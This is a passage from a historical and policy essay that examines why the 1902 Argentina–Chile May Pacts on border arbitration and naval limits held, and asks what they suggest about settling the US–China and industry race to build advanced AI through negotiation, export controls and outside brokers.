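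Britain's position was also weaker. In 1902 it was both countries' main creditor and the strongest naval power. By 1977 it had little influence over either, and it was Argentina's opponent in another dispute. This probably mattered less than the sea and the divisions among the commanders, since Argentina had helped choose the five judges and in 1978 also refused to go to the International Court, where Britain would have had no part in the case. The pope had no army or loans to offer, but he had no interest in the islands, and the rulers of two Catholic countries could give way to him without seeming to give way to each other.

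### The last gaps in the line

A 1994 decision weakens the claim that a country will accept an award only if it gets something from it. In 1991 Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Patricio Aylwin of Chile settled nearly all the remaining border questions by negotiation and sent one, Laguna del Desierto, to arbitration. Nobody had explored this stretch, between Lake San Martín and Mount Fitz Roy, at the time of the 1902 award. Five Latin American jurists, including one Argentine and one Chilean, heard the case in Rio de Janeiro.

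In October 1994 the arbitrators gave Argentina the whole area, about 500 square kilometres, by three votes to two. The lake drains to the Atlantic, but Chile had claimed only land that drained to the Pacific before the 1902 tribunal. The majority reasoned that the old award could not have given Chile more than it had asked for. Chile objected that nobody had known in 1902 where the water ran. It asked for a review, lost again in 1995, and handed over the land. Chile's defeat was as complete as Argentina's in 1977, but it involved a small, thinly settled valley and no sea, and Chile's elected government had chosen to arbitrate.

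South of Mount Fitz Roy the border enters the Southern Patagonian Ice Field, an ice sheet some 350 kilometres long. The 1902 tribunal did not rule on this stretch because the two countries' experts had agreed in 1898 on where the border ran, though no one had explored the ice. In 1991 Presidents Menem and Aylwin proposed a border of straight lines across it, but legislators in both countries objected. In December 1998 the two governments agreed on the southern part of the border. They also promised to draw the line between Mount Fitz Roy and Cerro Murallón, about 50 kilometres to the south, once they had made a joint 1:50,000 map. They have still not agreed on that line, and occasionally protest at each other's maps.

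## Why the agreement held

"The Pacts held" may mean that Argentina and Chile kept the terms, that their fleets stayed limited for the agreed five years, or that the two countries did not go to war. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a cause that explains one may not explain the others.

The evidence that both countries kept the terms is good until 1904 and thinner after that. Neither took delivery of an unfinished ship, and no complaint about the fleets seems to have reached Britain as arbitrator. Garay finds that both kept to the limits, although Chilean newspapers expected Argentina to take advantage of them. In November 1903 *El Mercurio* printed a rumour that the Argentine navy minister opposed handing over his country's two cruisers until Chile had sold its battleships. Chile sold its battleships about four weeks before Argentina sold the cruisers.

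The naval convention also kept the fleets limited for five years, as neither country ordered a battleship before it expired in 1907. But it held back planning for less than four years. In March 1906, according to Garay, Argentina announced that it meant to buy 14,000-ton battleships and ten destroyers.

That the two countries avoided war is the easiest of the three claims to establish, but it is also the hardest to credit to the Pacts. Argentina and Chile had not fought each other before 1902 either, even during the crises of 1878 and 1898. Lacoste writes that the Pacts opened a century of peace, but the naval convention was in force for only five years of it, and in 1978 Argentina came within hours of invading the Beagle Channel islands.

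### A small promise

Early foreign observers disagreed about the naval convention's value. Paul d'Estournelles de Constant, a French senator who campaigned for arbitration, told the Senate in 1905 that it was "of a capital importance". On 17 August 1907, when the convention had at most five weeks left, the second Hague peace conference congratulated both countries. Alfred Fried, an Austrian pacifist, could find out only that the two countries seemed to have started arming again afterwards. Two other writers, Toinet and Picard, thought the agreement was worthless.

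Wehberg, who collected these opinions and also found that both sides had kept to the agreement, added that other South American states had made striking cuts to their armaments at the same time. But Brazil adopted a large naval programme in 1904, so the cuts cannot have been as general as he thought. General cuts would weaken the case that the Pacts caused Argentina and Chile to reduce their armaments, because they would suggest a common cause, such as a shortage of money.

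Picard thought the promises were so easy to reverse that they would not have survived if either country had really needed ships. If so, Argentina and Chile may have kept the agreement because it required little of them.

The agreement held partly because it was easy to comply with, but giving up the unfinished ships was a real sacrifice, and Chile made it even when it had a new reason to want a stronger fleet. In November 1903 Panama broke away from Colombia with American support. Chile had been cultivating Colombia's friendship and sent a cruiser, but the United States would not let Colombia land troops. Garay, following the historian Emilio Meneses, attributes the failure of Chile's effort to the Pacts, which had reduced Chile's naval power. Chile still sold its two battleships in December 1903. They would hardly have deterred the much larger American navy, so Meneses's point is stronger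 as evidence that the limit required a sacrifice than as an explanation of what happened in Panama.

Picard's prediction about real need was never fully tested. Brazil's battleships created the need, but the convention expired before Argentina or Chile had ordered any battleships in reply. He was right to the extent that the two countries did not renew it.

### The quarrel behind the ships

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington thought the outcome of an arms race depended on the underlying dispute as well as the weapons. In *Arms Races* (1958), he defined a race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions with conflicting aims or mutual fears. He listed thirteen since 1840, including Argentina against Chile from 1890 to 1902. In his theory, war is least likely when grievances are low. When they are high, peace depends on a rough balance, in which one side's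 combined power and grievances match the other's. He described the South American race as ending in a "comprehensive agreement" on both borders and arms.

If Huntington is right, the limit held largely because the border award removed the main reason for using the fleets. The timing gives this some support, since the two governments agreed which ships to disarm only in January 1903, seven weeks after the award. But Chile's admirals had drafted most of that plan in October, before anyone in Santiago knew where the border would run.

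In Europe, by contrast, a territorial quarrel that nobody was trying to settle stood in the way of an arms limit. Lacoste notes that France refused to limit its arms at the Hague conference of 1899 while Germany held Alsace and Lorraine, which it had taken in 1871, and that Germany opposed arbitration. A European limit also had to satisfy more countries. When the tsar proposed general disarmament in 1816, the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, replied that it would be hard to fix a scale of forces for so many powers in such different positions (Wehberg prints the reply). Argentina and Chile had to satisfy only each other until Brazil began building warships.

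The best evidence that the border settlement mattered comes from the years after 1907. The naval limit no longer applied, and Argentina and Chile both bought dreadnoughts, but the border settlement was still in place and the purchases did not bring them close to war. They nearly fought in 1978, over islands that the 1902 award had not covered.

The border settlement is a weaker explanation for the signing itself. In May 1902 the arbitrator was close to a decision but had not yet made one. Arbitration had been under way since 1899, and both countries had kept buying ships.

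### An ocean each

The historian William Sater thinks the naval balance mattered less than each country's recognition of the other's dominance on its own coast. In *May Pacts (1902)* he writes that Argentina would stay out of the Pacific and Chile would respect Argentina's position in the Atlantic. His sources include Robert Burr's *By Reason or Force* (1965), a history of Chile's efforts to keep a favourable balance of power in South America.

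Garay agrees that Argentina recognised the Pacific as Chile's sphere, but thinks it did so in return for an advantage elsewhere. In his view the Pacts confirmed Argentina's naval superiority, whereas Sater describes a rough parity. Either reading fits the fleets. Chile had slightly more tonnage in the armoured cruisers that stayed in service, but Argentina had two more laid up, while Chile had laid up only the ageing *Prat*.

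Some Chileans thought their government had negotiated badly. Garay cites the naval historian Rodrigo Fuenzalida Bade, who argued that Chile could have given up five ships it already had, totaling 23,200 tons, and kept the two new battleships. Its fleet would have been lighter than Argentina's but faster and more powerful. Garay doubts, with good reason, that Argentina would have accepted this.

If Argentina did keep a lead, Chile put up with it for five years because of Argentina's promise about the Pacific. Julio Zegers had argued in 1902 that this promise made a weaker fleet acceptable. Huntington observed that some of the most stable balances in history were unequal. The French navy, for instance, was about two-thirds as strong as the British from the middle of the eighteenth century until the 1840s. A balance lasted if each side found it acceptable given its grievances against the other.

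Chile soon used its new freedom to sign a final treaty with Bolivia in 1904, and Argentina did not interfere. Garay Vera and Tapia Figueroa treat that year as a turning point, after which Chile relied less on military coercion and more on influence and cooperation. This is what one would expect if the promise about the Pacific mattered to Chile.

Neither the Preliminary Act nor the Explanatory Act divided the sea, so it is an overstatement to say that each country received an ocean. Argentina also continued to care about Peru. In 1911, President Sáenz Peña excluded Chile from his naval understanding with Brazil out of regard for Peru's feelings.

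What Argentina gained in return is less clear. Garay suggests that it also wanted to isolate Brazil, whose power was growing under the Baron of Rio Branco. But Rio Branco became foreign minister only in December 1902, so fear of his policy can't have been a reason to sign the Pacts in May. It may have encouraged Argentina to stay on good terms with Chile afterwards.

### Empty treasuries and British bankers

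Garay attributes the signing mainly to financial pressure. He writes that both treasuries were close to collapse by the time the presidents met in the Strait in 1899, and that lenders would not support more purchases. Barings and Rothschilds, afraid that both countries would default, pressed the British government to stop the buying. Without credit or British support, the two governments had to settle.

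By Garay's dating, however, the money was running out three years before the Pacts. During those years Chile bought a cruiser and destroyers, and both countries ordered large armoured ships. Chile later ordered its second dreadnought without having secured the money. Governments in this region often ordered warships first and looked for the money afterwards, so a shortage of funds was not enough to stop them.

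Lack of money better explains why Argentina and Chile kept the terms. Once both had signed, complying cost less than cheating. To save money, Argentina laid up more of its armoured cruisers than it had promised. A government that wanted to break the limit would have needed a large foreign loan, and lenders would have asked what it was for.

Lacoste puts more weight on Britain itself. He calls the British minister a decisive ally of the Argentines who wanted peace, and says British diplomats applied all the pressure they could to protect British investments. The telegrams of March 1902 suggest a milder British role, since Buenos Aires asked for help and London would give it only if both countries consented.

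British investors had money at stake throughout the race, so their interest in peace cannot explain why the two countries stopped in 1902 rather than in 1896 or 1898. Britain also had no power over the Genoa yard where Argentina was buying warships, and it did not stop Armstrong from building the Brazilian battleships that upset the balance a few years later.

Britain's help probably mattered more than its pressure. It made an offer that neither president was willing to make, took custody of the unfinished ships and was available to judge a dispute about the fleets. There is little sign that fear of Britain kept either country to its word after that. Neither seems to have come close enough to a breach to require a British response.

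### Ships that anyone could count

An agreement is also easier to keep if cheating is easy to notice. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals arm against each other when they could often reach the same outcome by negotiating and save the money. They argue that inspectors could solve the problem of cheating, but that inspectors who can see whether a country is keeping its promise may also see where it is weak. An agreement is possible only if each side can learn enough to trust the other without learning enough to gain a military advantage.

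No such difficulty arises if a country can watch its rival without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman give a condition for this in a model where one state might arm in secret and another watches it. In slightly simplified notation, an agreement without inspections can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheater risks. S is the two sides' combined benefit from the agreement, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt before it succeeds. The term in square brackets is the chance that the attempt comes to light, either because the rival detects it or because the new weapons appear. δ, a number slightly below one, makes future gains and losses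 count slightly less than present ones.

Suppose that an attempt to cheat has a one in ten chance of success in each period, and that success always exposes the cheater. If the rival detects nine in ten failed attempts, the chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 91 per cent. If it detects one in ten, the chance is 19 per cent. Cheating therefore puts almost five times as much of the agreement's benefit at risk in the first case as in the second.

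Large warships in 1902 could be monitored largely without inspectors. Argentina and Chile bought them from private yards in Europe, where both countries' diplomats and naval missions could follow the work, and a battleship took two years to finish. Coe and Vaynman use warships as their example of weapons that are big and hard to mistake for anything civilian. They find that the great powers limited their largest warships between the world wars, but not their armies or air forces, because spies could check the ships, while checking armies and air forces would have required inspectors.

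Inspections might not have revealed much in South America anyway. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press, and for weapons made in places that hold few other secrets. Newspapers in both capitals discussed the fleets constantly, and Argentina's navy minister had told Congress that he was short of crews. The yards in Genoa, Newcastle and Barrow held few Argentine or Chilean secrets beyond the ships themselves.

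Argentina and Chile could keep a naval limit without inspectors because warships were easy to count, but this gave neither country a reason to want a limit. The ships had been just as easy to count in the 1890s, when the two countries were racing. Huntington lists good information about a rival's forces among the conditions for an arms race, since a government cannot match a fleet it knows nothing about. Brazil's dreadnoughts were equally visible, and nobody managed to limit them.

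The agreement was most vulnerable to the quick purchase of a half-built ship, for which λ was higher. The king's custody and the notice rule both reduced this danger.

### Mitre, Roca and the war party

Lacoste gives political leaders much of the credit. In Argentina, former President Mitre called for calm in his newspaper, *La Nación*, while Zeballos, in *La Prensa*, argued for more arms. Mitre's side won with Roca's support. In Lacoste's account, European governments of the time could also have chosen arbitration, but made the worse choice of an arms race.

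Roca is not a clear example of a leader who wanted peace. As president from 1898 to 1904, he promised two ships for every Chilean one, ordered the cruisers of December 1901 and backed the settlement five months later. He may have wanted peace throughout and thought that strength was the way to get it, but something other than his wishes must have changed in early 1902. The same is true of Riesco, whose government ordered two battleships in February and was ready to give them up in April.

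Both men also had to manage public anger. Reyes (2026), in *Adalides de la “paz armada” en Sudamérica*, studies the agitation for war in Argentina between 1894 and 1902. He finds that the authorities promoted militarisation, which combined with an aggressive nationalism that sometimes turned against the country's own rulers. A president who had encouraged people to prepare for war could not easily be the first to propose disarmament. This fits Alberto del Solar's remark that neither president would ever have opened negotiations himself.

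Changes of personnel may have helped. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), domestic political uncertainty can make arms control between adversaries possible, for instance after a change of leader or during unrest. Chile had a new president in 1901, and each country appointed a new negotiator before the talks of 1902. But Roca remained president of Argentina, and the clearest effect of the new appointments was to remove two diplomats who had fallen out.

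The peace party's influence had limits, and leaders who opposed a war could still want a bigger fleet. Lacoste writes that the followers of Mitre and Roca refused Zeballos the money he wanted for arms against Brazil in 1908. By December of that year, however, Congress had voted for dreadnoughts.

### With and without a limit

The years before and after the Pacts allow a rough comparison, because arbitration and the naval limit did not begin or end together.

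| Period | Border | Naval limit | Large warships | Danger of war between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1896–98 | Arbitrator named but not yet at work | None | Both buying | High in 1898 |
| 1899–1901 | Case before the British tribunal; Puna divided | None in writing | A pause, then new orders | Low, then rising |
| 1902–07 | Award made and marked | In force | No new orders after May 1902 | Low |
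| 1908–14 | Mostly settled | Expired | Both buying, after Brazil | Low |

In the second period, arbitration alone did not stop the buying. But that period was not a fair test of arbitration in general, because the tribunal worked slowly, police and settlers were moving into the disputed valleys, and Argentina had promised nothing about Peru and Bolivia. A quick award might have done more to stop the buying.

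In the third period the two countries stopped buying warships and the danger of war passed, but too much changed at once to say which change was responsible. Within about a year, Chile's credit failed, Britain offered to help, Argentina promised to stay out of the Pacific question, the two countries limited their fleets, and the tribunal drew the border. Any of these could have contributed, and some probably worked only in combination. For example, Chile might have refused the naval terms if Argentina had not made its promise about the Pacific.

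Argentina and Chile never tried a written naval limit while they had no prospect of settling the border, which would have been the most useful case for comparison. The closest case is the informal pause that Roca and Errázuriz may have agreed to in 1899. It lasted less than three years, but the border was already before a tribunal, so its failure is only weak evidence that a naval limit needs a border settlement to hold.

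Peace continued without the limit in the fourth period, but the limit may still have been necessary in 1902. Huntington thought war most likely just before military superiority passes from one side to the other, and the ships on order would have shifted the balance twice by 1904. By cancelling them, the two governments avoided both shifts while the border was still being drawn and marked. Once the border was marked, they had less to fight about, and a new ship was less alarming. This account of what the limit contributed is plausible, but the balance had shifted in 1898 without a war.

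The historians Lauro Nono and Fabián Brown argue instead that Argentina's arming produced the peace. Garay disagrees, on the grounds that General Pablo Riccheri, the war minister who directed much of the arming, wanted war. But weapons can deter an enemy whatever their owner intends, and Argentina's strength may well have made Chile readier to negotiate. Still, when both countries took armoured ships out of service in 1903, relations improved. If peace had depended on large fleets, it should have become less secure.

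Huntington's theory fits the case less well than his description of how the race ended. He believed that the danger of war was greatest at the start of a race and fell as the two sides grew used to each other's purchases. In a 1987 reprint, the editor calculated that the races on Huntington's list that ended in war had lasted about five years on average, those that ended in arms control about ten, and those that faded away about twenty. These averages differ partly because war cuts a race short. Argentina and Chile came closest to fighting in the eighth and twelfth years of their race, by Huntington's dating, so years of competition had not made them safer.

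## Whether the disputes behind AI competition can be settled in the same way

Argentina and Chile wanted warships mainly because they might have to fight over land, and an arbitrator could divide the land. If the United States and China want powerful AI mainly to strengthen their positions in other disputes, settling those disputes should slow the race. If they want the most capable AI for its own sake, the race could continue even after they settled every other dispute.

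### Taiwan, trade and chips

The most dangerous dispute between the United States and China, over Taiwan, is much older than the AI race. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but takes no position on sovereignty over it. President Xi Jinping raised the subject when he met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States does not support independence for Taiwan. The United States has long used this wording, though Beijing would prefer it to say that it "opposes" independence.

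No arbitrator could divide Taiwan as the British tribunal divided Patagonia. China regards the island as an internal matter, and its people elect their own government. Taiwan is more like the Pacific question, which Argentina and Chile did not settle in 1902 either. Each stated its own policy in the Preliminary Act, and they left the land itself to Chile's treaties with Peru and Bolivia. The United States and China similarly set out their separate views of Taiwan in the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972. They have avoided war over the island since then but still arm for one. Argentina had less at stake in Peru and Bolivia, however, than the United States has in Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

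Trade is much easier to divide. In late 2025 the two governments agreed a truce in their tariff war, and in September 2026 they extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. By then China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Governments can settle differences like these by compromising on quantities, but a deal on soybeans gives neither country a reason to build AI more slowly.

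Chips are both the subject of a trade dispute and part of the AI race. Developers train AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, and the best are American designs. The United States bans their sale to China, and on 16 November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the new rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify their users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely smuggling routes.

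In 1902, neither Argentina nor Chile could cut off the other's supply of warships. Chile could complain to Italy about the cruisers Argentina was buying in Genoa, but it could not stop the sale. The United States can restrict China's supply of advanced chips, much as Argentina could have restricted Chile's supply of warships if it had owned Armstrong and Vickers, the British firms building Chile's battleships. It can therefore offer China something valuable by relaxing its export controls, but each chip it lets through reduces the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

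American officials already weigh limits on chip sales against the risk of a dispute with Beijing. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to its own export controls, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.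 China would still let foreigners use some AI services, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Even if that is true, the draft gives China more to bargain with.

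### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue".

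Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

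Reports on the Shenzhen meeting disagree. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish basic safety rules, but gives no terms. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology. Both may be right if the leaders agreed only that there should be some guardrails.

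These talks resemble the exchanges before the Pacts more than the Pacts themselves. The incident channel would be useful because it could stop an accident from looking like an attack. But in the Pacts Argentina and Chile gave up four ships, and neither the United States nor China has yet agreed to give up anything it is building.

### What the companies want

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment. A market can divide all of these so that several companies do well at once. But some founders also wanted to stop a particular rival from developing powerful AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over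 safety, founded Anthropic, which argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-minded developers should be at the frontier.

These companies have no border dispute that a judge could settle. Each can sincerely believe that the world would be safer if it led, and each new company founded on that belief adds another competitor. But the American companies are easier to restrain than Argentina and Chile were in one respect, because a single government could impose the same limit on all of them by law. It is less likely to do so while it is worried about China.

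### The belief in a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". People who think AI could produce such a lead usually start from AI's ability to do AI research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when it builds a model that makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival has built a similar model, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. It could then use the results to design weapons, break into an enemy's computers or build still better AI.

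Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used a version of this argument to defend chip controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can eventually help make smarter AI.

The example assumes that research becomes ten times faster and that the rival cannot catch up by copying. The gain may be much smaller if researchers must still wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, however quickly AI produces ideas. The rival might also steal the model, hire people who worked on it or train its own model on the leader's outputs.

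Past weapons give little support to the idea of a lasting lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't stop the Soviets from building one or force them out of eastern Europe. Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany launched its first dreadnought two years later. But bombs and battleships couldn't help design their successors, as AI might, so these cases don't rule out a lasting lead in AI.

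A different objection is that a capable model may take a long time to change much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in 2025. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they reasoned that new technology spreads through slow, messy changes across a whole society, which nobody can speed up just by buying more chips.

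The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a similar conclusion from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers by spreading machine tools and engineering skills throughout its economy. If AI works the same way, the country that invents the best model may gain less than the country that uses good models most widely, and more than one country could win.

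This argument is stronger for the economy than for war. A hospital has to retrain its staff and change its procedures before it gets much from a new model. But a government that wants to break into a rival's networks can use a model with a small team, and an army can order its units to adopt one. So a lead could bring a military advantage while most of the economy was still adjusting. Whether it lasted would again depend on how fast the rival caught up.

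A lasting lead is therefore possible but far from certain, and governments may act on the possibility. It is hard to tell how many officials believe a lasting lead is possible. The United States openly seeks to keep an edge over China in AI, but a government might want such an edge for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

### A promise the leader could break

The belief makes a fair division hard to sustain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when both would save money by agreeing on the likely result in advance. One of his answers is that a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later.

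In a simple version of his model, two countries are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won. While each has an even chance of winning, it can expect 40 from a war (half of 100, minus 10) and would accept any share above that, so an equal split suits both. If one country then gains a lead that raises its chance of winning to 95 per cent, it can expect 85 from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves the other with 15 at most. Both can foresee this, so the country that would fall behind has little reason to trust an equal split today, and good reason to race or even to attack first.

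Land did not cause this problem in 1902, because a few more valleys in Patagonia would not have let Argentina conquer Chile. The unfinished warships might have, but the two countries gave them up in the same bargain that dealt with their other disputes.

In 1898, some Chileans wanted to fight before Argentina's new cruisers arrived. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), argues that fear of a decisive AI lead would have a similar effect, and that a state which saw a rival close to dominance would sabotage the rival's AI projects, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. The paper suggests that the threat of sabotage could deter both sides from trying for dominance. It might, but each government would have to judge correctly how close the other was, and a mistake could start a war.

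### Which to negotiate first

China has sometimes insisted on addressing political disputes before limiting weapons. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A gentler approach would be to start with a dispute that is easier to settle. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust.

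Huntington's theory of arms races supports this order, since he thought war was least likely when grievances were low. But settling disputes is slow compared with AI development. Argentina and Chile took 21 years to get from their border treaty to the award, and the United States and China have disagreed about Taiwan since 1949, while developers release stronger models every few months. If either government believes that a lead in AI would be decisive, it would keep racing even after a settlement.

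Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to limit AI first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its builders, and they call for an international ban on developing it. If they are right, no country would gain by building it, and even two governments that agree on nothing else share an interest in stopping.

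The Cold War shows that rivals can limit weapons without settling their disputes. President Richard Nixon signed the first strategic arms agreements in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But political disputes could still disrupt arms control. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the next treaty, and the Senate never approved it. Both sides nevertheless kept broadly to the treaty's limits until 1986.

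The best objection to limiting AI first is that it requires both governments to fear AI more than they fear each other. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that the American government does not. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of power would believe that a limit helped its rival, and would have a strong motive to cheat if it thought a lead in AI would be decisive.

The remaining choice is to negotiate everything together, as in 1902. Fudan University (2026) takes a mild version of this view, welcoming the leaders' decision at the May summit to bring AI into a wider strategic dialogue. It considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The 2025 truce shows that the two governments can trade concessions on different subjects. China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, and the United States suspended a rule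 extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

In a larger bargain, the United States could give China some access to chips in return for Chinese limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI. The United States would accept a matching limit, and the two countries would jointly record each side's policy on Taiwan. No such exchange is under discussion. Linking these subjects would also mean that a quarrel over one could stop progress on all the others. An American arms sale to Taiwan, for example, might shut down the AI incident channel, which both countries need most when relations are bad. González and Terry ran the same risk, but they had only three subjects to settle, and both presidents had already decided to stop buying ships.

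Negotiating the disputes and the limit together still looks like the best of the three options for limiting capability. A limit removes the shift in power that makes other promises hard to trust, and concessions on other issues give each side a reason to accept it. Modest safety measures can be negotiated separately. The two governments have already agreed on the incident channel without settling anything else, and they would do well to keep it out of any larger bargain.

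### Shareholders and lenders

In 1902 the adviser to Chile's possible lenders opposed a loan because he expected Chile to spend the money on arms. The people who finance AI have mostly encouraged the competition instead. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its shares closed 17 per cent up on the first day, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. In the same week the chipmaker Nvidia reported profits well above expectations. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, much as Armstrong sold ships to both navies, but it has also invested in several of its customers.

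Part of the difference is that Chile depended on lenders, while AI companies can also raise money from shareholders. A lender to Chile could get back no more than the loan and the interest, however well Chile did in a war, and might lose everything if Chile lost. Shareholders in an AI company can make many times their money if it wins, so they have reason to accept a risky race. Chile also couldn't buy two battleships from its tax revenue, whereas the largest technology companies pay for much of their construction from their own profits and do not need a banker's consent.

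Borrowing has become more important as data centres have grown, and lenders can refuse. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not back a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle was developing for OpenAI. Oracle replied that its development partner had chosen a different investor. Either way, the concern was the deal's terms, not the danger of AI. Other investors were also available, whereas Chile had found it much harder to replace the German banks.

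Voters may be a stronger restraint than lenders. In November 2026 Americans approved about 38 of 44 local limits on data centres, and Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45 per cent of planned US capacity (Linford 2026, *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout*). The companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index then lost about $1.8 trillion in value. *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout* (Linford 2026) links this fall to the votes, but share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's successful first day of trading came only two weeks later. Still, if investors come to expect long delays, new data centres will become more expensive to finance.

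Such a squeeze would fall mainly on American companies. In 1902 both countries were short of money, and both depended on London, where Barings and Rothschilds could work together for a settlement. No pair of banks has similar influence over the United States and China. Since January 2025 American rules have prohibited many investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others, while Chinese developers can draw on state funds and large domestic companies. If only American investors pulled back, the US government might see a reason to negotiate, but it might instead pay for the data centres itself.

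## What an outside party could do for an agreement on AI

Britain brought Argentina and Chile together, judged their border dispute, marked the border on the ground, held the unfinished warships and bought two of them. It made the purchase with its own money, but its authority to do the rest came from the two governments, which had asked for its help.

An agreement on AI would need somebody to do most of these jobs, though not necessarily the same outsider for all of them.

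### Bringing the two sides together

In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain's services again, saying that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he presented the country as an honest broker. On 30 November he called the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. He wants it to contain four "guardrails", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last guardrail, which is broader, is that AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

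None of the four would limit how capable a model may become, so they resemble the policy statements in the Preliminary Act of 1902 more than the naval convention. That should make them easier to sign, but Burnham has reason to want more. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, told him that present safety methods have "significant limitations". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute added that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems.

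In 1902 Britain would not act until both presidents wanted its help. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before his announcement, but a deal between countries would need President Trump and President Xi. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety soon after the Washington summit in September (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The two governments also have their own AI dialogue and incident channel, so they need a go-between less than Argentina and Chile did. Britain could still be useful if both wanted a limit but neither wanted to propose one first.

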